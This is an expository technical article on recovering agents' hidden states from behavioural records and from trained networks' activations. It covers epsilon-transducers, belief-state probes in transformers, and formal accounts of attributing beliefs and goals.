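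Researchers first tested the method on three artificial agents with known rules. One agent had to remember a signal from the entrance of a maze, ignore misleading signals in the corridor, and turn the correct way at the end. From 1,000 runs, the method recovered a five-state controller that matched the agent's behaviour exactly. For the rats and mice, controllers with only a few states reproduced the recorded behaviour with high accuracy. Some of the controllers corresponded to known models of decision-making, such as a running count that gradually gives less weight to older evidence.

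These states are not causal states. The next state can be random even when the action and observation are known, so an observer may have to keep a belief state. The analyst also fixes the number of states before each fit and compares several fits. Even without randomness, the number of fitted states can differ from the number of causal states. One of the artificial agents bases each action on its last two observations, and its fitted controller has four states, one for each pair. Under the definition of Baltieri and colleagues, the same agent has two causal states, because the model receives the newer observation as an input and its state only has to store the older one.

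*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* takes a related approach with very small networks. It argues for using them because hand-built models of learning, although simple, often describe behaviour incorrectly or incompletely by reflecting the researcher's assumptions.

### What a whole-loop study would need

The ant and rodent studies estimate only the agent's side of the loop. Chen and colleagues measured transfer entropy in both directions, which gives the strength of each link but does not identify the states on either side.

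The ant records already contain both an ant's movements and the changes in its neighbour count, so a first attempt would need no new experiment. An analyst could model the ant's surroundings, including the other ants, by using the movements as the input and the changes in neighbour count as the output. Treating each pair of movement and neighbour-count values as one of four symbols would give the joint process. The analyst would first have to put the two values in a definite order within each second, and the model of the surroundings would hold only for the ways these ants happened to move.

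## Why one behaviour can come from different internal mechanisms

An analyst who knew exactly how an ant would respond to every possible sequence of inputs would have a complete model of the agent channel. The analyst still would not know how many internal states the ant has, whether one of them stores a past event or a coming action, or which parts of its nervous system are involved. Behaviour does limit the possible answers, but how much depends mainly on whether the agent's memory changes at random.

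*AI in a vat*, by Rosas and colleagues, examines how a designer should choose among the many simulated worlds that would look the same to an AI agent whatever it did. The paper derives its main results for environments, but the same mathematics applies to the many agents that would behave the same way in every environment.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

A starting distribution over memory states and the following probabilities define a transducer:

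P(output, next state | input, present state).

The inputs in this definition do not have to be actions. The theorems assume that outputs never depend on later inputs, which is true of both agents and environments. They therefore also hold for agents, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs.

The swap changes the timing because the action comes first within each step. The environment's output can therefore depend on the input from the same step, but the agent's output cannot. Rosas and colleagues allow for this with input-Moore transducers, which produce the output from the present state alone and then use the input to update the state. Baltieri and colleagues instead pair each observation with the next action.

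The choice affects whether the latest observation counts as memory. If it does, an agent that only repeats its observations has two states instead of one. The reset-and-hold controller has three states either way.

Inferring an agent's hidden state from a record also requires that the environment respond only to what the record contains. A poker log that lists cards and bets would break this condition if an opponent could read the player's face. The opponent's next bet would then carry information about the player's memory that the player's own recorded bets do not.

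### What behaviour determines

Two memory states are interchangeable if, for every input, they have the same probability of producing a given output and moving into a given group of interchangeable states. Merging such states, which is called bisimulation, leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The output and the next group have to match jointly. Suppose one state moves to A after producing a 0 and to B after producing a 1, and another does the reverse. If both outputs are equally likely, the two states agree on the outputs and on the next groups taken separately, but merging them would change the behaviour. (The definition of bisimulation that Rosas and colleagues print makes the separate comparison. Their definition of a reduction, which they treat as equivalent, makes the joint one.)

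A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future outputs beyond what the recorded history already provides:

I(state; future outputs | history, future inputs) = 0.

Merging the interchangeable states of any predictive model gives the epsilon-transducer (*AI in a vat*, Theorem 3). In a predictive model, the state adds no information about future responses beyond what the history provides. Every state the agent could be in after a given history must therefore give the same future responses as the history itself. These states are interchangeable, and each merged group matches one causal state.

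This result applies to any agent whose memory starts in a known state and updates by a fixed rule based on what the agent sees and does. The actions may be random, as long as the record includes them. The history then determines the memory, so the memory cannot contain information about the future that the history lacks. Each memory state belongs to exactly one causal state, so the causal states give a coarse description of the agent's memory.

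The map also sets a minimum memory size. An agent that behaves like the reset-and-hold controller and updates deterministically needs at least three memory states, and so at least two binary switches. In the original environment, its memory must hold at least 1.52 bits on average, which is the entropy of the three causal states.

### Agents with internal randomness

The minimum no longer holds if private coin flips change the agent's memory. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example, the Simple Nonunifilar Channel, that one can read as an agent. At each step the agent receives a 0 or a 1 and should answer with the same symbol. It has two modes:

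- In mode A it answers correctly, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability.
- In mode B it answers correctly and stays in B half the time. Otherwise it gives the wrong answer and returns to A.

An observer who has just seen an error knows that the agent is in mode A. Correct answers make this less certain, because the agent may have moved to B without any visible sign. After n correct answers in a row, the relative weights of A and B are 1/2ⁿ and n/2ⁿ, so the probability of mode B is n/(n + 1). The chance that the next answer is wrong is half of that:

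P(error | n correct answers) = n / (2(n + 1)).

This gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, rising towards 1/2. Every value of n gives a different forecast, so the epsilon-transducer has infinitely many states although the agent has two.

An analyst who assumed the epsilon-transducer was the agent's mechanism would describe an agent that counts its correct answers and becomes more error-prone as the count rises. Such an agent is possible and would behave identically to the two-mode agent, which doesn't count anything.

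The counting agent would also store more. Its memory would hold 2.71 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the two modes. Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, prove a lower bound that holds for every kind of agent, with or without private randomness. They call it the channel excess entropy:

E = I(history; future outputs | future inputs).

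The history can affect future outputs only through the agent's memory, so the memory must hold at least E bits of information. For the two-mode agent, E is 0.15 bits, so its behaviour alone implies at least 0.15 bits of memory. The epsilon-transducer's 2.71 bits are a minimum only for agents without private randomness.

For a random agent, a causal state corresponds to one or more belief states. If b(s) is the observer's probability that the memory is in state s, then after an observation o and the agent's response a it becomes

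b′(s′) = (1/Z) Σ P(a, s′ | o, s) b(s),

where the sum is over s and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Rosas and colleagues prove that these belief states form a predictive model of the same behaviour, so they too merge into the epsilon-transducer. They add that even a finite mechanism can have infinitely many belief states, which may form intricate fractal patterns.

An agent with a fixed update rule can still behave randomly if its starting state is random and unrecorded. For example, it could draw a long list of coin flips before its first step and then read off one flip at a time. It would have no randomness after the draw, yet it would behave exactly like an agent that flips a coin at every step. *AI in a vat* describes an extreme version, a transducer whose response to every possible sequence of inputs is fixed in advance. A more ordinary example is a program whose random number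 generator starts from an unrecorded seed.

### Several smallest models

Searching for the smallest model, with or without private randomness, may not identify the mechanism, because a behaviour can have several smallest models.

Suppose an agent performs two actions in each trial. The first is left or right with equal probability, and the second repeats the first with probability 0.8. At least three mechanisms would produce this behaviour:

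- **Memory.** The agent chooses the first action by a coin flip and stores it. It then repeats the stored action with probability 0.8.
- **Plan.** The agent chooses the second action in advance, by a coin flip. Its first action matches the plan with probability 0.8, and it then carries out the plan.
- **Preference.** The agent picks a side by a coin flip, and each of its two actions independently goes to that side with probability 0.887.

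Each mechanism has three states, one between trials and two in the middle of a trial. They all produce the same records, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. The epsilon-transducer matches the memory mechanism because causal states are groups of histories, so the match is not evidence that the agent remembers its first action.

Looking inside the agent in the middle of a trial would separate the three:

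| Mechanism | Stored side matches the first action | Stored side matches the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100% | 80% |
| Plan | 80% | 100% |
| Preference | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Bisimulation cannot turn one of these models into another. It only merges states that give identical predictions, and none of the three has any.

Rosas and colleagues use the canonical dimension to judge whether a model could be smaller. It is the rank of a table like the table of histories and tests used in predictive state representations, but with a row for each memory state instead of each history. Each cell gives the probability of a sequence of outputs, given a sequence of inputs, when the agent starts in that state. For a model with n states, sequences of up to n steps are enough to find the rank.

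Their Theorem 1 states that if the rank equals the number of states, no transducer with fewer states produces the same behaviour. The theorem needs a further condition, because it fails for an agent that decides each fair coin flip one step ahead. The agent's two states, "next action left" and "next action right", give different rows, so the rank is two, but an agent with a single state could produce the same coin flips.

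The original table, with a row for each history, avoids this problem. No transducer that produces the behaviour can have fewer states than the table's rank, even if it uses private randomness. The rank is one for the coin flips and three for the two-action trials, so the three-state memory, plan and preference models of those trials are all as small as possible.

As of April 2025, Rosas and colleagues knew of no general algorithm that directly builds a transducer with as many states as its canonical dimension, even when such a transducer exists. Researchers had not fully solved the simpler problem of reducing hidden Markov models, which have no inputs. "Smallest model" is also ambiguous, because the model with the fewest states may not store the least information. The two are guaranteed to be the same only among predictive models.

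### Models with negative probabilities

For some behaviours, no ordinary transducer is as small as the rank allows. For example, an agent has two switches, and four commands set them to any combination of on and off. There are also two questions, one about each switch. When asked either question, the agent answers correctly and then turns both switches off, so it can never answer both questions about the same setting.

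| Switches | Chance of "on" if asked about the first | Chance of "on" if asked about the second |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0 | 0 |
| Off, on | 0 | 1 |
| On, off | 1 | 0 |
| On, on | 1 | 1 |

All four settings give different answers, so bisimulation merges none of them. But the last row equals the sum of the two middle rows minus the first row, and the same relation holds for every longer sequence of commands and questions, so the canonical dimension is three.

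An ordinary transducer with three states cannot reproduce this behaviour. With the two chances as coordinates, the four settings are the corners of a square. Averages of three states all lie within a triangle, and no triangle inside the square contains all four corners.

Rosas and colleagues get around this with generalised transducers, which allow negative "quasi-probabilities" as long as the predicted outputs have ordinary probabilities. In the example, a generalised transducer can keep the first three settings as its states and represent "on, on" by giving them the weights −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. The chance of "on" for the first switch is then (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, as it should be, and the same calculation works for the second switch.

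If a generalised transducer's canonical dimension is below its number of states, a linear transformation can always reduce it to one with fewer states. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds the transformation. However, the states of the reduced model can't be sampled, because a simulation cannot put the agent in "off, off" with probability −1. The model therefore gives the right probabilities for the answers without any sequence of memory states that could have produced them. It also isn't predictive, since the history no longer picks out one of its states. Such a model is useful for calculation but is not a candidate for the agent's mechanism.

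### Unused and duplicated memory

A given behaviour requires a minimum amount of memory, but a controller can have more than that. A version of the reset-and-hold controller could store every action and observation since it was switched on and still choose its actions from its present mode alone. Rosas and colleagues show that a model that stores the entire history can reproduce any behaviour, and they compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget. Bisimulation would reduce this controller's infinitely many memory states to the same three causal states.

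Engineers also duplicate memory on purpose. A controller might keep three copies of its mode and follow the majority, so a fault in one copy does no harm. No sequence of observations would reveal the spare copies, but damaging them one at a time would. Memory that matters only after some rare input is different, because an experimenter can find it by trying that input.

The amount of memory a behaviour needs also depends on whether the memory is classical or quantum. Kechrimparis and colleagues compare agents that imitate two particle detectors. The first detector reports each particle one step late, and the second misses some particles and cannot detect anything for one step after a detection. If particles arrive in 90% of steps and the second detector misses 70% of those that arrive when it is ready, imitating it takes more classical memory than imitating the first (0.75 bits against 0.47)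 but less quantum memory (0.30 bits against 0.47).

### Dividing an agent into modules

An analyst may also want to know whether an agent consists of separate parts. *From monoliths to modules* starts with the easier direction, which is building a large transducer from small ones. Suppose one module turns x into y using memory r, and another turns x and y into z using memory s. The combined transducer follows the rule

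P(y, z, r′, s′ | x, r, s) = P(y, r′ | x, r) × P(z, s′ | x, y, s),

where r′ and s′ are the next memory states. Factoring a transducer means recovering such a product from the combined behaviour.

If the analyst has recorded the internal variables, they can test whether one of them, R, could be the memory through which X drives Y. For this to hold, the past must provide no further information about the future of R and Y once the present value of R and the future of X are known. The paper measures violations of this condition with intransducibility, which is zero exactly when X, R and Y could be the input, memory and output of a transducer.

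Without internal recordings, the analyst can only ask whether some transducer could turn X into Y. The relevant quantity is acausality:

AC = Σ I(past Y; future X | past X),

with one term for each time step. It is positive when past values of Y contain information about future values of X that the past of X does not. Suppose a robot has two lamps. Lamp X shows a new coin flip at every step, and lamp Y repeats it one step later. The acausality from X to Y is zero. From Y to X it is 1 bit per step, because lamp X already shows what lamp Y will show next. The test therefore identifies X as the driver.

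The factoring algorithm looks for the smallest group of variables that the remaining variables could drive. It removes this group as the last module and repeats the search on what is left. The result may not be unique, because several groups can tie for smallest. For instance, if both lamps always show the same coin flip at the same time, either could drive the other.

Even when behaviour factors into modules in only one way, those modules may not match the physical parts. Suppose a robot has two buttons and two lamps, and each lamp shows whether someone has pressed its button an odd number of times. The behaviour factors into two modules with one bit each. One such robot might have a separate chip for each lamp. Another might store the right lamp's state on one chip and whether the two lamps agree on a second, then combine the bits from both chips to set the left lamp.

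The two robots respond identically to every sequence of button presses, but a fault would affect them differently. In the first robot, a flipped bit on either chip changes only one lamp. In the second, a flipped bit on the chip for the right lamp changes both lamps. The modules found from behaviour therefore show that the task divides in two, but not that the hardware does.

*From monoliths to modules* proves that combining the epsilon-transducers of two modules gives the epsilon-transducer of the whole, so an analyst could estimate small modules separately and join them. The result holds only if the first module produces every signal that would reveal a difference between the second module's states. Suppose the second module stores the last input and reveals it only when it receives a 1. If the first module never sends a 1, the stored input doesn't affect the combined behaviour, and the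 joined model has more states than it needs.

The method covers only networks in which signals flow in one direction. In a closed loop, a thermostat's past settings help predict future temperatures, so the acausality from readings to settings would be positive even though the readings drive the settings. Replaying fixed observations removes this feedback. Both tests need joint probabilities over long histories, which are hard to estimate. The paper includes no empirical case studies.

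### What further knowledge adds

Knowing how an agent is built can rule out mechanisms that are consistent with its behaviour. If the agent that copies its input has only one bit of memory, it cannot be counting its correct answers. If it has no source of randomness, it cannot be switching modes by coin flips. Similarly, the two-action agent cannot be following a plan if it chooses its second action only after performing the first.

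Internal recordings can separate mechanisms that no behavioural experiment could, and they are easiest to obtain from trained networks. A recording shows what information a variable contains, but not whether the agent uses it. Testing that requires changing the variable and observing the behaviour.

| Additional assumption | What becomes recoverable | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic update from a known starting state | A coarse map of the memory, and a minimum for its size | Unused and duplicated memory |
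| Minimal memory, with deterministic update | The complete diagram of states and transitions, apart from the names of the states | How the hardware stores the states |
| Minimal memory, with private randomness allowed | The number of states, if a known model is as small as the rank of the history table allows | Which of the smallest mechanisms the agent uses |
| Known architecture | The settings of that design that fit the behaviour, sometimes only one | Different settings that give the same behaviour |
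| Resource limits | A shorter list of mechanisms, without those that need more memory or randomness than the agent has | The choice among mechanisms within the limits |
| Internal recordings | Whether a recorded variable could serve as the memory, and whether it reflects past or coming actions | Unrecorded variables, and whether the agent uses what the variable contains |

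## Comparing inferred states with the inside of trained networks

A trained network is easier to examine than an animal because an experimenter can record every number it computes. An experimenter who also designs the process that generates the training data can calculate exactly what an optimal predictor would have to store, then look for that information in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it reads an input.

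Most experiments of this kind use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and outputs probabilities for the next one. At each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

### One belief update by hand

The usual test process, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three tokens, a, b and c. In one version, the state stays the same at each step with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The new state then emits the matching token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

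An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a, the belief becomes 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C. Suppose the next token is b:

1. Move the belief forward one step. A gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and B and C get 0.26 each.
2. Multiply by each state's chance of emitting b. This gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052.
3. Divide by the sum, 0.304. The new belief is 0.316 for A, 0.513 for B and 0.171 for C.

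This is the belief update from the previous section without an input. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Different histories lead to infinitely many points, which form a fractal.

### Fitting a map from activations to beliefs

The test then takes four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next token of the process.
2. Run it on many histories. After each one, record the activation vector v and compute the correct belief b.
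3. Find the matrix W and vector c that minimise the average squared distance between Wv + c and b. The same W and c must serve for every history. This fitted map is a linear probe.
4. Compare the fit with controls.

The controls matter because even a random network's activations depend on recent tokens, which carry much of the information about the current state in Mess3. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the fit comes from this dependence alone. Shuffling the beliefs among the histories shows whether the probe could produce the right shape from unrelated data. Testing the probe on new histories checks for overfitting, and fitting it to an alternative target shows whether the activations match the beliefs in particular.

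Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran this test first, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They found the fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream of a transformer trained on Mess3. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the histories and tested the probe on the other 80%. When they fitted the probe to shuffled beliefs, it mapped every history to the centre of the triangle.

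Finding the beliefs inside a network trained on Mess3 doesn't rule out that the network represents only next-token probabilities. In the version above, the chance that the next token is a equals 0.26 + 0.22 × (belief in A), and the same formula holds for b and c with the beliefs in B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and the network has to compute those probabilities anyway.

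Shai and colleagues' other process, Random-Random-XOR, distinguishes between the two explanations. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor has to remember the first bit to work out the third. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the decoded beliefs agreed well with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The probe needed the activations of all layers together, since no single layer contained the whole pattern.

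A failed linear probe would not show that the information is missing. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

A successful probe also does not identify which mechanism generated the data. The memory, plan and preference mechanisms from the previous section all produce the same two-action trials. After any history, an observer's belief about one mechanism's states is a linear function of the belief about another's, so a probe that recovers one of these beliefs also recovers the other two.

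### How attention constrains the update

Bayesian updating is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before. A transformer instead processes all positions at once, using attention, which adds up vectors from the current and earlier positions with non-negative weights. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do under this constraint. It can start from the long-run probabilities and add a separate correction for each token:

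belief ≈ π + Σ ζⁿ × [P(state | token n steps back) − π]

Here π is the long-run distribution, the bracket gives the correction for that token at the time it appeared, and ζ = 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55, so each step back in time reduces a token's influence by 45%.

For the history "a, b", this sum gives 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, compared with the correct 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. It leaves A slightly more likely than at the start, whereas the correct update makes A slightly less likely. (The formula that Piotrowski and colleagues print for the corrections does not quite match their description of it and makes each one about 29% smaller. A linear probe can absorb this difference in scale.)

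The activations of a one-layer transformer matched this account. Attention weights fell off roughly as 0.55ⁿ, and just after the attention step the activations formed the fractal that the sum predicts. The next part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the correct belief geometry, in a way that Piotrowski and colleagues have not fully described. The match after attention was close when each state's chance of emitting its own token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and it weakened gradually outside that range.

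The theory also predicts that one attention head is not enough when x exceeds 1/3. In that range ζ is negative, so tokens an odd number of steps back must count in the opposite direction, which a single head cannot do with non-negative weights. In the experiments, transformers with one head formed an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, while those with two heads found the solution the theory predicted. This is stronger evidence than a good probe fit because it connects the decoded pattern to a specific limit on performance.

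### Mixed sources and quantum-like beliefs

Language models adapt to their input text without further training, which is called in-context learning. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this ability as updating beliefs about which source produced the text. In the paper's main test, each training sequence came from one coin in a bag of coins with different biases.

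Suppose the coins land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the network receives flips of the fair one. Before any flips, an optimal predictor's average loss is 1 bit. It rises to 1.020 bits after one flip and 1.031 after two, because any early imbalance suggests a biased coin. It eventually falls back towards 1. Trained transformers closely followed the predicted curves. With many coins, the average excess loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so it halves whenever the context doubles. These experiments measured only predictions, so they show that the networks behave as if they update beliefs but don't show where or how the networks store them.

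Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, returned to studying activations, this time in networks trained on processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of these, the Bloch Walk process, can be generated by a single quantum bit. Another, the Moon process, can't be generated by any finite quantum system, although three numbers are enough to summarize any history. For transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), they compared the angles between beliefs decoded from the activations with the angles between the correct beliefs. As an alternative target for the comparison, they used a model that uses only the last three tokens.

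| Process | R² for the smallest generator's beliefs | R² for the three-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Untrained networks also fitted poorly, and they are a better control than the three-token model. That model treats any two different windows as equally far apart, however similar their forecasts, so almost any network that places similar forecasts close together would fit it badly.

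"Quantum" refers to the shape of the set of beliefs, which no triangle or other finite simplex reproduces exactly. The networks do no quantum computing. As with the generalised transducers of the previous section, a few real numbers can replace an infinite list of states.

### Factored representations

A world with several independent parts has far more joint states than any one part. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five three-state processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so the data didn't label the separate processes. Beliefs about the joint state would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each process need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions in total, and they lose no information if the processes are independent.

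After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The predicted number was 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint beliefs, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The directions for different parts were nearly perpendicular.

The researchers then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. This links the parts, because an observer who doubts a token must also doubt what it indicates about all five. Keeping a separate belief about each part therefore loses information. The networks still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later, most clearly at high noise levels. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the representation with separate beliefs. A trained network may therefore lack distinctions that an optimal predictor would make, even when it has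 room for them.

In these experiments, as in Mess3, each part's belief corresponds exactly to its next-output probabilities. The experiments therefore show how the networks arrange predictive information, but do not test whether they store more than the next prediction requires. Ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs showed the same tendency less clearly, especially at larger sizes.

### Agents that act

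All these networks only predict, whereas an agent trained for reward can ignore anything that does not affect its reward.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested five types of recurrent network trained by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. They measured the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief about the environment. This measure detects nonlinear encodings that a linear probe would miss, but does not show how the network encodes the belief.

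In one task, the agent sees a signal at the start of a 50-step corridor and must remember it to turn towards a treasure at the end. The mutual information rose during training and correlated with reward (0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of log₂ 102 = 6.67. Only 1 of those bits concerns the treasure, and the rest encode the agent's position, which matters to Q-learning because later rewards count for less. The correlation was weaker in the other tasks, between 0.53 and 0.60.

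Lambrechts and colleagues then added randomly drifting variables that did not affect reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the agents' memory lost information about these variables and gained information about the relevant ones. Both kinds of information help to predict observations, so an optimal model of the environment channel would have to keep both. The agents' memory was therefore not a complete environment model.

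Two other studies support the same conclusion. Mikulik and others (2020), cited by Lambrechts and colleagues, found that the memory of recurrent agents and the information used by the optimal policy could be mapped onto each other with little error. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) found belief-like representations in recurrent networks that, like animals, must estimate future reward from incomplete information.

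*Emergent World Beliefs* uses a transformer trained on records of poker games. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) argues that predictions about the rest of a game should be linear in the belief b about the hidden state s:

P(future | h) = Σ b(s) × P(future | s)

This holds only if s includes everything the players' choices depend on. In the reset-and-hold system, for example, a belief about the hidden bit is not enough, because the controller's next action depends on its mode.

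### State machines extracted from policies

An older approach turns a network's memory into discrete states. Researchers in the 1990s extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks trained to recognise formal languages. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extended the idea to agents. They added components to a trained policy network to force its memory and observations into discrete codes while preserving its behaviour. The codes and the transitions between them form a finite-state machine, which standard methods can minimise.

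Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimisation can merge states with different meanings. For example, a network that imitates the reset-and-hold controller might use one code for "reset because the first hold produced a 0" and another for "reset because there have been two holds". Both lead to the same behaviour, so minimisation merges them into mode α. The merged machine describes the agent's behaviour well but hides a distinction in the network's memory. Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimised machine and simplify it while preserving the policy's main decision points. They applied this method to seven Atari games and three control tasks.

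### Which model does a decoded state belong to?

Baltieri and colleagues warn that researchers must say whether a decoded state belongs to a model of the environment, the agent or the joint process before calling it a belief or a predictive state. They note that existing work on transformers looks for beliefs about the environment, and suggest also looking for beliefs that a system has about itself or about its interaction with the environment. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have separated these three kinds of model.

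The reset-and-hold system would allow one. An experimenter would train one network to predict observations after random actions, another to predict the controller's actions after random observations, and a third to predict the ordinary coupled record. All three would then receive the same histories, each beginning with a reset:

| Pair of histories | Environment state | Agent state | Joint state |
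|---|---|---|---|
| 01 11 11 and 00 10 | Different | Same | Same |
| 01 and 00 | Different | Same | Different |
| 01 and 01 11 10 | Same | Different | Different |

Each kind of model gives a different pattern across the three pairs. Probing only for the environment's hidden bit could mislead the experimenter. If the third network stored only the five joint states, a linear probe for the probability that the bit is 1 would still have an R² of 0.54, because the joint state determines that probability whenever the controller is about to hold. The fit would be perfect if the experimenter tested the probe only in those situations, so the test has to include histories for which the candidate models differ.

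Real networks often keep unneeded details, such as the last token, so activations will differ somewhat even for pairs marked "same". The experimenter would need to compare these differences with those in untrained networks, then change the activations to find out which differences affect the network's output.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

The main objection to probing is that a network may contain information without using it. For example, the network trained on the coupled record might still hold the old sensor reports when the controller is about to reset, although they no longer affect anything it has to predict. Shai and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they established the geometry of the beliefs but did not directly test whether the network uses that geometry to update them.

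An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter copies part of the activations from the network's run on one history into its run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed model predicts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which examines how language models track what story characters believe, measures this with interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of cases in which the altered network and the altered model give the same output.

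For the network trained on random actions, the experimenter could copy the decoded belief from 01 11 11 into a run on 00 10 and then supply a hold. If the network uses the belief, its forecast of a 1 should rise from 0.11 to 0.90. Copying the whole residual stream would be a weak test, because it could carry over the finished forecast along with the belief. Copying only the directions the probe identified and checking forecasts several steps ahead would be a stronger test.

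Researchers have begun to apply such tests to hidden Markov models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives pretrained language models sequences generated by hidden Markov models, varying the number of symbols and the randomness of the transitions and outputs. For each candidate algorithm, it fits an eight-dimensional probe, then swaps those same eight dimensions between sequences to compare how well the probe reads the information with how much the information affects the output. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) similarly requires that proposed discrete states predict transitions in held-out data and that changing them have the specific effects they imply.

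For agents, the evidence is mostly correlational. Lambrechts and colleagues show that networks with more information about the relevant state earn more reward, but training could increase both without one causing the other.

### Beyond small synthetic processes

The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In natural text, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress them. The results on factored representations suggest one kind of compression, but the experimenters knew the parts beforehand. Nobody can compute the correct beliefs for natural text, so the basic procedure has no target to fit.

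*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore searches large pretrained language models without a known target. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. It then groups related features and looks for groups whose activations fill a triangle or higher-dimensional simplex, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. The method was first validated on a small model with known beliefs. In the large models, only one group had support for a belief interpretation from both passive prediction and intervention. This is some evidence that such geometry occurs in models of natural language, but too little to show how common it is.

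## When an inferred model supports talk of beliefs and goals

The three-state model of the reset-and-hold controller predicts the controller's next action after any sequence of observations, but nothing in the state diagram represents beliefs or goals. To say that the controller wants something from the hidden bit, and holds again when it believes it has found it, an analyst has to add a model of the environment to serve as the controller's beliefs, a goal that ranks the possible outcomes, and the assumption that the controller does what would best serve the goal if the beliefs were true.

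The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Researchers who formalise it study whether a suitable belief and goal exist for a given behaviour, how many such pairs exist, and what evidence could distinguish them.

### Pairing behaviour with a belief and a goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, start from observable behaviour alone. They define a policy one step at a time, as the probabilities of the next action together with a new policy for each action the agent might take and each observation it might then receive. The new policy is the behaviour that remains after that step. For the reset-and-hold controller there are three such remaining behaviours, one for each causal state. (McGregor and colleagues call the policy itself a transducer, although it has no internal states.)

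The supposed belief and goal come together in a teleo-environment. This is a channel that takes actions and returns an observation plus a signal with two values, "success" and "nothing". The agent never receives the signal. Its goal is to make success occur at least once, and S(π, ε) is the probability that this happens when policy π meets teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal if

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε)

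for every policy π′ in some class, which may contain all policies or only those that need limited memory. An analyst may then attribute to the agent the belief that the world works like ε and the goal of producing a success. The agent's real environment plays no part in the definition.

McGregor and colleagues prove that the attribution can evolve by Bayesian updating, which matters because an attribution that had to start afresh after every step would be of little use. If a policy is optimal for ε, the policy that remains after an action and an observation is optimal for ε conditioned on that action, that observation and the absence of success so far.

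The last condition is needed even though success may in fact have occurred, because a second success adds nothing, so the agent's later choices matter only if it has not yet succeeded. Suppose a teleo-environment requires action 0 until the first success and action 1 afterwards, and each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the agent complies. Always choosing 0 is optimal. If the analyst updates after one step on the action and observation alone, the result is a mixture in which success has already occurred with probability 3/4. In this mixture, always choosing 0 has a success probability of 13/16 and always choosing 1 has 15/16, so the original policy no longer looks optimal.

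The theorem also requires the class of policies to be closed under splicing. If two policies in the class could both have produced a given record, the class must also contain a policy that follows the first except after that record, where it continues like the second. The class of all policies meets this requirement, but the class of unifilar machines with at most n states does not, and McGregor and colleagues construct a case where the theorem fails for it. An analyst who calls an agent "as good as possible with n memory states" may therefore be unable to describe it as updating its beliefs.

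### Which behaviours have a goal

Every policy is optimal in a teleo-environment where success never occurs, so requiring a policy to be optimal for some teleo-environment rules out no policies. A stricter standard requires a teleo-environment in which the observed policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this standard if and only if it is deterministic.

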